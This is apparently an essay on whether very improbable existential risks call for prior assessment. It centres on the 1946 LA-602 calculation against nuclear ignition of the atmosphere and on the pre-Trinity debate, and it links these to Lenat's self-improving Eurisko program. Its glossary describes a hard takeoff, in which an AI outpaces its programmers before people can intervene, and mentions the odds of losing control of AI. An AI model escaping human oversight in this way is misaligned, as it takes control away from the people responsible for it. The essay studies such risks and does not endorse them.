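# Assessing very unlikely existential risks: atmospheric ignition, early self-improving programs and new AI systems

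## The claim and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some actions seem to carry a very small existential risk, and people disagree about how much attention such risks deserve. One view is that when an action might cause an existential catastrophe, someone should assess the danger before anyone acts, even if the catastrophe looks very improbable. An assessment here is a written analysis of whether and how the catastrophe could happen, detailed enough for other people to check.

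Two cases dominate the discussion. The first is the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, detonated the first nuclear device. According to The Irish Times, scientists on the project speculated from 1942 that the heat of an explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. In 1946, three physicists wrote up a calculation to show that the air would not burn.

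Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb. These could modify one another, including the heuristics that did the modifying. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) linked Eurisko to atmospheric ignition and argued that Lenat took a tiny but real risk when he first switched the program on.

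The claim calls for analysis beforehand because people usually make things safe by learning from accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of car airbags. Before manufacturers introduced them on a large scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many body weights, including those of infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them lightly, and engineers then reduced the injuries by studying the real accidents. Nobody can study an extinction afterwards and correct the design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error is unworkable for such dangers, and the philosopher Toby Ord likewise argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that they require foresight because they allow no second chances.

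### Assessing, reducing and stopping

People discussing these dangers often conflate three recommendations: to assess the danger, to spend money on reducing it, and to call off the action that might cause it. The argument directly supports only the first. Spending money or calling off the action may be right in a particular case, but the mere possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to show that either is.

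Asteroids illustrate the difference between assessing a risk and reducing it. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies, and that with enough warning people would have a good chance of diverting one with a rocket and a nuclear bomb. Cataloguing is assessment, and keeping a rocket ready is risk reduction. Whether the rocket is worth its price depends largely on how many large bodies the catalogue contains, what orbits they follow, and how soon any of them will come close, so a person could sensibly pay for the telescopes and refuse to pay for the rocket. Bostrom also makes the seriousness of a risk depend partly on whether human action can change its probability much, which someone has to establish separately for each danger.

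A case for stopping must also weigh the danger against what the action would achieve and account for the chance that somebody else will go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky's position in 2001 shows that a person can want a risk assessed without wanting the work stopped. He found it disturbing that nobody had treated Eurisko as a risk, but he was also planning to build something far more capable. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which aimed to create a self-improving AI that would surpass human beings, and he expected to be its lead researcher. In the contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked the policies of regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign.

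The separation is not perfectly clean, because analysis takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect to show that practical decisions can call for a different standard of evidence than science does. It is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with one that fails. The suspicion is not established science, but it is a good enough reason to inspect the engine. The inspection still delays the passengers, though, and one that took ten years would amount to a ban. An assessment also has little point if it could not change anybody's plans. Anyone who accepts the claim therefore accepts some delay, and accepts that a bad enough finding would be a reason to reconsider, without having to presume that the finding will be bad.

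Beyond assessing existential risks, Bostrom calls for a willingness to take decisive preventive action and to bear its moral and economic costs, and Ord wants humanity to act now to reduce the danger. But both also assume that the existential risks of the coming century are substantial, and Ord holds that the total is real and growing. That premise, if true, supports spending on prevention whatever one thinks about tiny probabilities, but their case for urgent action does not automatically extend to a particular danger whose probability is tiny.

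The claim also leaves open who the "someone" should be. Bostrom points out that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, which markets may undersupply because everybody benefits and nobody can charge for the benefit. The same seems true of assessments. A laboratory that pays for one bears the whole cost and any embarrassment, while the rest of the world also becomes safer.

### Probability when the event was impossible

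Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, so in everyday speech one might say that the Trinity test never carried that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this usage with the grass snake. A person who does not know whether the snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the snake is harmless.

Bostrom uses the word "risk" differently. He calls the detonation the first man-made existential risk, even though he grants that atmospheric ignition was physically impossible. On his account, an event is a risk if there is some subjective probability of disaster given the knowledge and understanding available at the time. A subjective probability is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, so it can be above zero for an event that later turns out to have been impossible.

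Bostrom prefers this sense because people can only base decisions on the information they have. The woman with the snake has to decide whether to pick it up. The snake will not harm her because it has no poison, but she does not know that. She can use its markings, her memory of the local species, and a field guide if she has one. Checking the field guide is like carrying out an assessment. It does not change the snake, but it may bring the probability of harm she should assign close to zero, or raise it sharply. So the later discovery that ignition was impossible does not mean that the physicists wasted their time on the calculation, since they had no right to feel reassured until somebody had done it.

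Bostrom describes a "subjective" probability as the best current estimate, so not just any opinion will do. He mentions betting odds as one way to picture it, but says this fails for extinction because it would be foolish to place a bet that nobody could collect. There are also no past cases to count. Engineers can infer how often a familiar component fails from long experience of its use, but for a new type they depend on expert judgement, which they have to keep revising. Estimates for a technology that might end human history depend on the same kind of judgement, with more at stake.

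More recently, some people have speculated that high-energy collisions in particle accelerators might produce a small black hole, or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Bostrom grants that such outcomes seem impossible under the best current physical theories, but observes that physicists run the experiments because they do not really know what will happen.

This usage makes it very easy for something to count as a "risk". Bostrom writes that, for all-out nuclear war, it is enough that people cannot be sure it would not exterminate humankind. Taken literally, that standard would include nearly every new undertaking, since people are seldom sure of anything. But he does not apply it so literally. He left solar flares, supernovae and supervolcanoes off his list of possible sudden extinctions because they seemed too unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale. The "might" in the claim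 needs a similar limit. A reasonable minimum is that somebody can describe a mechanism by which the action would cause the catastrophe, as the bomb's designers could.

The emphasis on what people know also connects the claim to the Precautionary Principle, a family of rules about new and possibly harmful technologies. Bostrom thinks the principle's core wisdom is that decisions must rest on subjective risk, and the claim about assessment relies only on this core. He warns that stronger readings, such as those about who bears the burden of proof when someone proposes a risky new procedure, easily become simplistic.

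### The other terms

The definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The loss must be permanent, so a brutal world regime that fell after a decade would not qualify. Bostrom treats an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as a possible existential catastrophe, but he excludes a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because humanity would keep its potential even if the targeted cities were destroyed. His definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which allows for the view that something valuable could outlive the human species. Under the definition used here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it.

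The expected loss from a possible harm is its probability multiplied by its size. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would kill 500 people, the expected loss is half a death a year. Many risk analysts call this quantity "the risk", a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. A separate name for it avoids confusion, because a harm can be very unlikely and still have a large expected loss.

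An upper bound is a value that, according to some argument, the true quantity does not exceed. For example, Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and he thinks an asteroid would probably have to be larger than that to kill everyone. If both claims are right, the chance of extinction by asteroid in an average year is below about 1 in 500,000, and we can say this without knowing the exact chance. If either claim is wrong, the true chance could be above the bound.

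Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. One example is a program that rewrites its own learning method and then uses the better method to find the next rewrite. The definition excludes a chess program that gets better at chess by playing a million games. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), traces the idea back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that beyond some threshold AI would improve itself recursively and far surpass human abilities. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* classes Eurisko, a small-scale attempt, as a self-improving AI in a limited domain that could not reach human-level general intelligence.

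A hard takeoff is a rise from limited to far superhuman ability that happens before people have time to notice the change, agree on what it means and intervene. Yudkowsky gives the time as days or hours in his glossary. For example, a system's programmers might still be able to outthink it on Monday, but by Wednesday it would have surpassed every human expert.

Recursive self-improvement does not have to lead to a hard takeoff. Each round of changes may yield less than the one before, or may need months of computing time. In either case, the people in charge could keep up. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that a sudden burst of self-improvements might fade almost immediately.

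## The 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the secret Los Alamos report LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it cannot establish what anyone had worked out before the test. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975) that the report was declassified in February 1973. The nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher and Langanke give the year as 1979 in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), but that must be too late, since Batzel could already cite the report as open in 1975.

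The three men applied a general test for whether a fire spreads. A burning patch heats the material next to it. If that material then releases energy faster than it loses it, it stays hot and heats the material beyond it. If it loses energy faster, it cools and the fire goes out, however hot the spark was. The fuel in this case would be atomic nuclei, the dense, positively charged cores of atoms. The burning would be fusion, in which two nuclei collide and form new nuclei that fly apart with more kinetic energy than the original pair had. Chemical burning releases about one electronvolt per atom, while fusion releases millions, so physicists measure fusion energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

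They use the same unit for temperature, because the temperature of a gas reflects the typical energy of its particles. A gas at 1 MeV is at about 11.6 billion degrees. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees, according to a 1946 article by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of the theory division at Los Alamos, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020.

### What hot air could gain

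Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are less tightly bound than those of oxygen or argon, so they can release more energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore considered collisions between two nitrogen nuclei the most dangerous reactions. Of the several possible outcomes, the most favourable, as Wiescher and Langanke explain, produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and it releases 17.7 MeV by the report's figures. The three men assumed that every nitrogen reaction released this amount, although some would release less. They excluded one outcome that releases more, in which the two nuclei merge completely. This happens rarely, and it gives off its energy as gamma rays, which would escape the hot region without heating it.

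They also needed to know how often the reaction would happen, which nobody had measured. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The three men assumed that every nitrogen nucleus that struck another would react, so they used the physical size of the nuclei as the cross-section, which gave 2 barns.

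A cross-section of 2 barns for all collisions is generous, because both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Batzel puts the energy they need to get close enough to fuse at about 8.6 MeV. Slower nuclei usually bounce off, but occasionally they get through by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The physicist George Gamow had worked out in 1928 how the chance of this falls as the energy drops. The three men therefore did the calculation twice. One version used 2 barns for all collisions, ignoring the repulsion. The other used 2 barns only above the energy needed to overcome the repulsion, and reduced the figure below it according to Gamow's theory.

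The constant cross-section exaggerates the reaction rate several hundredfold in a gas at a temperature of 1 MeV, but only slightly at 10 MeV. This is because, by the standard formula for the energies of particles in a hot gas, fewer than one in 500 collisions carry more than 8.6 MeV at the lower temperature, compared with nearly four in five at the higher one.

The energy gain per nucleus is its reaction rate multiplied by its share of the energy from each reaction. Ordinary air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. At 10 MeV, two of them approach each other at an average of roughly 19,000 kilometres a second. With a cross-section of 2 barns, each nucleus would react at a rate of about 150,000 times a second, and so survive for about seven microseconds. Each reaction uses up two nuclei, so each nucleus accounts for half of the 17.7 MeV, and the gain is about 1.3 million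 MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus. If the cross-section is constant, the gain varies as the square root of the temperature, because the speed of the nuclei does.

Some other reactions could have added to this total. The three men worried about hydrogen, which is scarce in dry air but which an explosion over the sea could throw up as steam. A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, a smaller target for nitrogen than another nitrogen nucleus. They estimated the cross-section at about 1 barn and concluded that hydrogen could not raise the danger above the level they had already assumed. The fragments of one fusion might also strike fresh nitrogen before they slowed down. For neutrons and alpha particles, the measured cross-section peaked at only about an eighth of a barn, a small addition to the 2 barns in the main sum.

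### How it loses energy

At these temperatures electrons separate from their atoms, so the air is a mixture of free nuclei and electrons. The fragments of a fusion reaction transfer their energy quickly to other nuclei, which have a similar mass, and much more slowly to electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. The electrons therefore settle at a far lower temperature than the nuclei.

The energy nevertheless escapes through the electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation, mostly X-rays, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves the hot region. To find the rate of loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose a temperature for the nuclei and calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it.

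The three men argued that ignition would be no easier in a ball of hot air large enough to trap its own radiation, as the inside of a star does. Trapped radiation has to fill the space it is in, and filling that space with radiation at anything like the temperature of the nuclei would take many orders of magnitude more energy than all the nitrogen could release. Batzel later calculated that if every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused and none of the energy escaped, the air and its radiation would settle at a temperature under 1.5 thousand electronvolts, less than one six-thousandth of 10 MeV. More than 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation.

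### The safety factor

The 1946 report defines the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, a heated region could stay hot and ignite the air around it.

Once the calculation includes the electrical barrier, energy losses in relatively cool air are thousands of times greater than gains, because hardly any nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. As the temperature rises, more nuclei clear the barrier and the gain climbs steeply. The loss climbs more slowly, because the electrons lag further and further behind the nuclei in temperature, which limits their radiation. According to the abstract, which Wiescher quotes at length in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, the factor by which loss exceeds gain falls to "only about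 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". The three men called this feature "disquieting".

The factor of 1.6 does not imply a narrow escape, because it applies to air at more than 110 billion degrees, over five thousand times as hot as the centre of a star. Wiescher and Langanke say that bombs heat the atmosphere only to a few million degrees. The factor also rests on a deliberately overstated gain. For gains to equal losses at that temperature, the true gain would have to be 60 per cent larger than the overstated one.

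Wiescher and Langanke also write that the growth of weapons, from the 20 kilotons of Trinity to 200 kilotons and more, reduced the estimated safety margin. That claim needs qualifying, because the safety factor depends on how hot the air gets, and a bomb ten times as powerful does not make the air ten times hotter. Much of its extra energy heats a larger volume of air instead. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dealt with volume separately, in the part of their report that is easiest to work through by hand.

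### How large a bomb it would take

Suppose a bomb did heat some air to 10 MeV. If the hot region were very small, the alpha particles would escape before giving up their energy, and the reaction would lose that energy as well as the energy lost as radiation. The three men took 57 metres as the distance over which an alpha particle would transfer a substantial part of its energy, and therefore as the radius of the smallest ball of air that could sustain the burning.

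A ball of that radius has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. Heating them takes about 7.5 × 10³² MeV. Fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the heating would require 1,500 tonnes of metal, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The three men thought that at most about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the nuclei, the rest being radiation, so the requirement rises to 150,000 tonnes. The 20-kiloton Trinity bomb got its energy from the fission of about one kilogram.

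The ball needs the energy of nearly 30,000 megatons of TNT, even if none is wasted. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, released about 50 megatons.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives two reasons for not treating the question as settled. The first is that a hydrogen bomb was expected, which would get much of its energy from the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium nuclei carry only a single charge, so deuterium fusion radiates less than a fission explosion and could pass more of its energy to the nuclei of the air. The second is that the ball might not have to be so large. If two nitrogen nuclei turned into carbon and oxygen instead of magnesium and an alpha particle, the fragments would carry more charge and stop sooner, and a radius of about 7 metres would be enough. That reduces the volume, and therefore the energy,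 by a factor of about 540, from thirty thousand megatons to roughly 55, which is close to the yield of a bomb the Soviet Union later exploded.

So size alone could not rule out ignition by every future bomb. In the 7-metre case, the atmosphere is again protected because the burning region would lose energy faster than it gained it. The reaction that makes carbon and oxygen releases only about 10.5 MeV. If every nitrogen collision led to this reaction, the energy gain would fall in proportion and the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The smaller ball and the larger energy release belong to different reactions, so a fire could not have both in full.

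### The further loss from Compton scattering

The calculation so far assumes that radiation leaves the hot air without hitting anything. That is not quite right for a ball tens of metres across, because a particle of light travels about 40 metres or more through air before it hits an electron. In these collisions, called Compton scattering, the light and the electron exchange energy. When the electrons are very hot, the light gains energy on average. The electrons therefore cool and draw more energy from the nuclei, which leaves the nuclei with less energy for fusion.

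This loss grows with the size of the fire, because light that takes longer to escape hits more electrons and carries off more energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller imagined a burning shell that had expanded until they could treat it as a flat wave, and they calculated how fast light would spread through it. Scattering would begin to stifle the wave after a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. A fire large enough to keep its alpha particles would therefore lose energy through scattering. According to the abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this extra loss would prevent even bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres from starting a chain reaction in air.

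### Exaggerating the danger, and the closing doubt

Early in the report the three men adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They did not know the cross-section, so they took the largest value that seemed physically reasonable. The energy per reaction varied, so they used 17.7 MeV throughout. They left out several effects that would have drained energy from the explosion before it could heat the air, because the sizes of those effects were uncertain.

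LA-602's figure for the energy that hot nitrogen produces is an upper bound, so it is a poor estimate of the real value. The bound is enough to show that the air could not burn, provided that the energy loss still exceeds it. Using an upper bound also avoided a series of difficult measurements, because it did not matter whether the cross-section was 0.3 barns or 0.9 as long as it was below 2.

They recognised that this method has a limit, since one can exaggerate only the quantities one has thought of. On the last page they conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might maintain itself in the atmosphere, though they thought it a distant prospect. They added that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. A safety factor above 1 does not rule that out, because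 it concerns only whether a fire keeps going.

They concluded that it would be unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But they found the argument complex, noted the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", and called further work highly desirable. This is more guarded than the abstract, which uses the word "impossible", partly because the abstract's claim rests on the losses they had calculated, while on the last page they allowed for a process they had not calculated.

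### What later measurements and calculations found

The missing experiments came within a few years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating nuclei, which began work in 1952, and a young physicist named Alexander Zucker used it to fire nitrogen at nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke report that, because of secrecy, nobody told him directly why the result mattered. He and others found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than their size had suggested. Later measurements indicate that the cross-section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the value the three men had assumed. Using 1 barn halves the gain and doubles the lowest safety factor to about 3.2. The three men had also relied on Gamow's theory for collisions below the barrier, and according to Batzel the measured fall-off agrees well with it.

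Batzel was writing because Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, had revived the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the sea in a November 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An official at the federal energy agency asked Livermore for comment, and the laboratory ran the problem again with modern computer models.

The laboratory's simulation used assumptions even more favourable to ignition than those in the 1946 paper. The simulated bomb released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond. The nitrogen cross-section was five times the geometric value above the barrier, and it stayed at 1 barn down to 5 keV, where nitrogen hardly fuses. For the other reactions, the laboratory used values between ten and a thousand times those measured in experiments. The air near the bomb still cooled quickly by radiation, and the reactions stopped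 after producing less than 2.5 per cent as much energy as the bomb. This is stronger evidence against ignition than a larger safety factor would have been. In the 1946 calculation, a fivefold cross-section would more than cancel the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, so the air could have gained more energy than it lost. In the simulation, the air did not stay hot long enough for that to happen.

Batzel also pointed to the stars, which contain nitrogen, reach high temperatures and have had billions of years to react. If nitrogen burned far more easily than the theory predicts, astronomers should have seen the effects, and they have not. Bethe had made a similar comparison in 1946, arguing that nuclear reactions in the material around an atomic bomb must be rarer than those in the stars because the material is cooler. These arguments do not depend on every step of LA-602 being right.

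Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, gave the most general treatment in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (1979). While LA-602 had analysed whether one particular fire would spread, they derived the conditions that any flat layer of gas or liquid, on a planet or a star, must meet for a nuclear detonation to travel through it for an unlimited distance. They covered detonations in which matter and radiation are at similar temperatures and those in which the matter is much hotter, as in the fire of LA-602. Allowing for chains of fusion reactions, they found that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

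Weaver and Wood also found that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do, about one part in 300 instead of one in 6,000. Such a bomb would have 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 Soviet test. In the 1975 Livermore calculation, a sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, did not carry a detonation. The results most likely differ because the earlier sea calculations used an initial explosion of 500 megatons, while Weaver and Wood allowed one 40,000 times as large.

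Some people had thought water more dangerous than air because it is so much denser. Density has no direct effect on the safety factor, since packing the nuclei together speeds up fusion and radiation equally, but it does reduce the energy needed to start ignition. In a substance twice as dense, particles travel half as far before they stop, so the smallest ball that could burn has an eighth of the volume and needs only a quarter of the energy. But the sea consists mainly of oxygen and ordinary hydrogen, which make a poor fuel. Wiescher notes that a proton is extremely unlikely to join an oxygen nucleus and releases little energy when it does.

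Wiescher told Advanced Science News in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that in general the atmosphere was not dense enough for any bomb to burn it. He added that people in the early test programme had not known how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not consider one reaction between neutrons and nitrogen. Fission bombs release a great many neutrons, and when a neutron strikes nitrogen it can turn it into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. This reaction cannot ignite anything, but it happened on a global scale. By the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and some of it is still in people's bodies.

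## How the ignition danger was judged before the Trinity test

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote LA-602 after the Trinity test, so nobody can have relied on it when deciding to detonate the first bomb. Popular accounts sometimes get the order wrong. For example, HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) places the report six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller had already studied the question during the war, but most of the evidence about that work is what the people involved recalled years later.

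### From Berkeley to Los Alamos

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Teller asked whether the heat of a fission bomb might make the nitrogen in the air react. Bethe, who was there, described this in a 1991 interview that the science journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). One early idea for a hydrogen bomb was to use the same heat to ignite a vessel of deuterium. The worry about nitrogen was natural at the time, because the physicists thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite. They later found that it was very difficult.

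Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought atmospheric ignition "a terrible possibility" and took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked by a lake in Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe placed it in 1942. Wiescher and Langanke also date it to 1942, and report that, according to Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest*, he and Oppenheimer concluded they would need further experiments to confirm that the air could not burn. But by the time of the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to depend on theory.

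In 1942 Bethe made his own estimate of whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute", and that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions. As Bethe remembered it, Teller soon accepted this, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from seeing Compton.

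At Los Alamos, Teller nevertheless gave the problem to Konopinski for a fuller calculation. They apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the argument in LA-602 existed before the test, or whether Konopinski had by then worked out the further losses from Compton scattering.

Bethe's recollections need some caution. In 1991 he was describing events from almost fifty years earlier, and he dated a press interview with Compton to about 1947 or 1948, though it appeared in 1959. In a comment that Horgan printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and played down both the effort and the lingering concern of 1945. Wellerstein thinks the physicists could not dismiss the idea as nonsense as easily as Bethe later did, though he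 does not think they expected the air to burn.

### Evidence from 1945

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the bomb project, wrote an account of the Trinity test the day after it. In the National Security Archive's transcript of his *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, he describes lying on the ground ten miles from the bomb, facing away from it. He had expected a quick flash, but the white light seemed to last for seconds. He immediately thought that something had gone wrong and that the atmosphere had ignited, an event "once discussed as a possibility and jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". Then he turned over and watched the fireball through dark glass.

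Conant's note is good evidence that the idea had reached the project's senior administrators and that people were still joking about it minutes before the explosion. The words "once discussed" suggest that he considered the matter closed. His moment of fright is weak evidence that the physicists still took the danger seriously. As Wellerstein points out in *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (2012), nobody had seen an atomic explosion before, so it is not surprising that the old fear came back to him. In a book excerpt on the history site Bunk, the physicist Emilio Segrè also recalled briefly wondering whether the air was catching fire.

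Conant does not name the joker, but Bethe said in 1991 that Enrico Fermi had offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. According to Bethe, Fermi did not believe it could and only wanted to relieve the tension, though a few people may have taken the bet. Time printed a version in which an unnamed scientist offered ten-to-one odds on a bet that the magazine called "uncollectible", so the odds are not evidence of how likely anyone thought ignition was.

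The physicists also held a serious pool on the size of the explosion. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and Teller 45,000. The true figure was about 20,000. The guesses differed by a factor of 150, which shows how poorly the physicists could predict the bomb's behaviour, but the case against ignition did not require an accurate guess of the yield. Bethe's wartime estimate relied on the expected temperature, which was so far below the temperature required for ignition that a larger yield would not have raised it enough.

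The philosopher David Hawkins, who wrote the official history of wartime Los Alamos, reported an even stronger argument that the energy loss would exceed the gain "no matter how high the temperature", so "science and common sense" ruled out ignition. But Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961) was written in 1946 and 1947, according to its title page, so Hawkins may have been summarising LA-602. We therefore cannot tell from his account what the physicists had shown by July 1945.

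On 31 October 1945, a few months after the test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that he thought the risks had been greater at the first test, when the physicists' conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Even so, his letter makes it harder to accept Bethe's later claim that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity.

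In March 1946, Bethe published an answer to the worry about extrapolation. He argued that the nuclei in the heated air would have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory. Theory was much more reliable at low energies than at high ones, where new phenomena might appear, and Gamow's account of tunnelling had agreed with every low-energy experiment on light nuclei. The main remaining danger was an undiscovered resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. Bethe wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak. He could therefore be confident without any measurement of nitrogen fusion, although his argument covered only the temperatures he expected a bomb to produce.

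### Three in a million

The well-known claim that the scientists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton. As Inside Science quotes her, Compton said he would not proceed if calculation proved that the chances of vaporising the earth were more than "approximately three in one million". Buck then wrote: "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

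Three in a million was therefore the highest probability that Compton would accept. Buck claimed that someone had calculated the actual probability, but she said only that it was slightly below this limit.

That second claim is hard to believe, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the calculated probability had fallen just below the highest one Compton would tolerate. LA-602 does not contain a probability, and its safety factor of 1.6 cannot be converted into a chance of disaster without judging how likely the inputs or the theory are to be wrong, and by how much. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not estimate this numerically. Bethe also said that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's.

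It is also doubtful that Compton set a limit of three in a million. Bethe thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The limit also fits badly with one of Compton's most famous remarks, that Nazi "slavery" was preferable to risking the end of humanity. Taken literally, that remark rules out accepting any chance, however small. Science Musings (1992) attributes nearly the same words to Compton's own writing, so the remark is better supported than the number. Compton may have set such a limit, but Buck's article is weak evidence that he did, and weaker evidence that anyone calculated a probability to compare with it.

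Later writers changed the figure. In a note to the Bethe interview, Horgan wrote that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds to be "slightly less" than one in three million. The Guardian (2025) used nearly the same words in reporting on the physicist Max Tegmark, who has used Compton's name for the probability of losing control of AI. One in three million is a ninth of Buck's figure of three in a million, and both articles leave out that she presented hers as a limit.

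About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them gives about 6,900 expected deaths, while the mistaken figure gives fewer than 800. The Second World War killed more than 6,900 people on an average day. Someone who counted only the people then alive, and who expected the bomb to shorten the war by even a day, could therefore have thought Compton's limit acceptable. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It also leaves out consent, since almost none of the 2.3 billion knew about the risk.

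### The exchange between Dudley and Bethe

Horace Dudley repeated Buck's number in his 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but treated it as the probability the project's scientists had found. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but thought there were already many good reasons to oppose it and no need to add a false one.

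Dudley accepted some of the criticism in a second letter and then suggested that ordinary hydrogen might burn in the oceans. The *Bulletin*'s editor ended the correspondence there, joking that letting Bethe respond might set off a chain reaction "which we could probably not contain". He explained that the hydrogen reaction would need temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

Bethe was right about the physics. If the laws of physics do not allow the air to burn, new explosions do not each carry a small chance of igniting it, although Dudley's use of the figure implied that they did. This does not mean that a physicist in 1942 should have assigned ignition a probability of zero. Bethe himself first judged the reaction very unlikely, and soon after the war, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". By 1976 he also had the results of the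 Oak Ridge experiments and of several further calculations. A subjective probability should change with the evidence, and Bethe's language became more definite as the evidence improved.

### Trinity as a precedent

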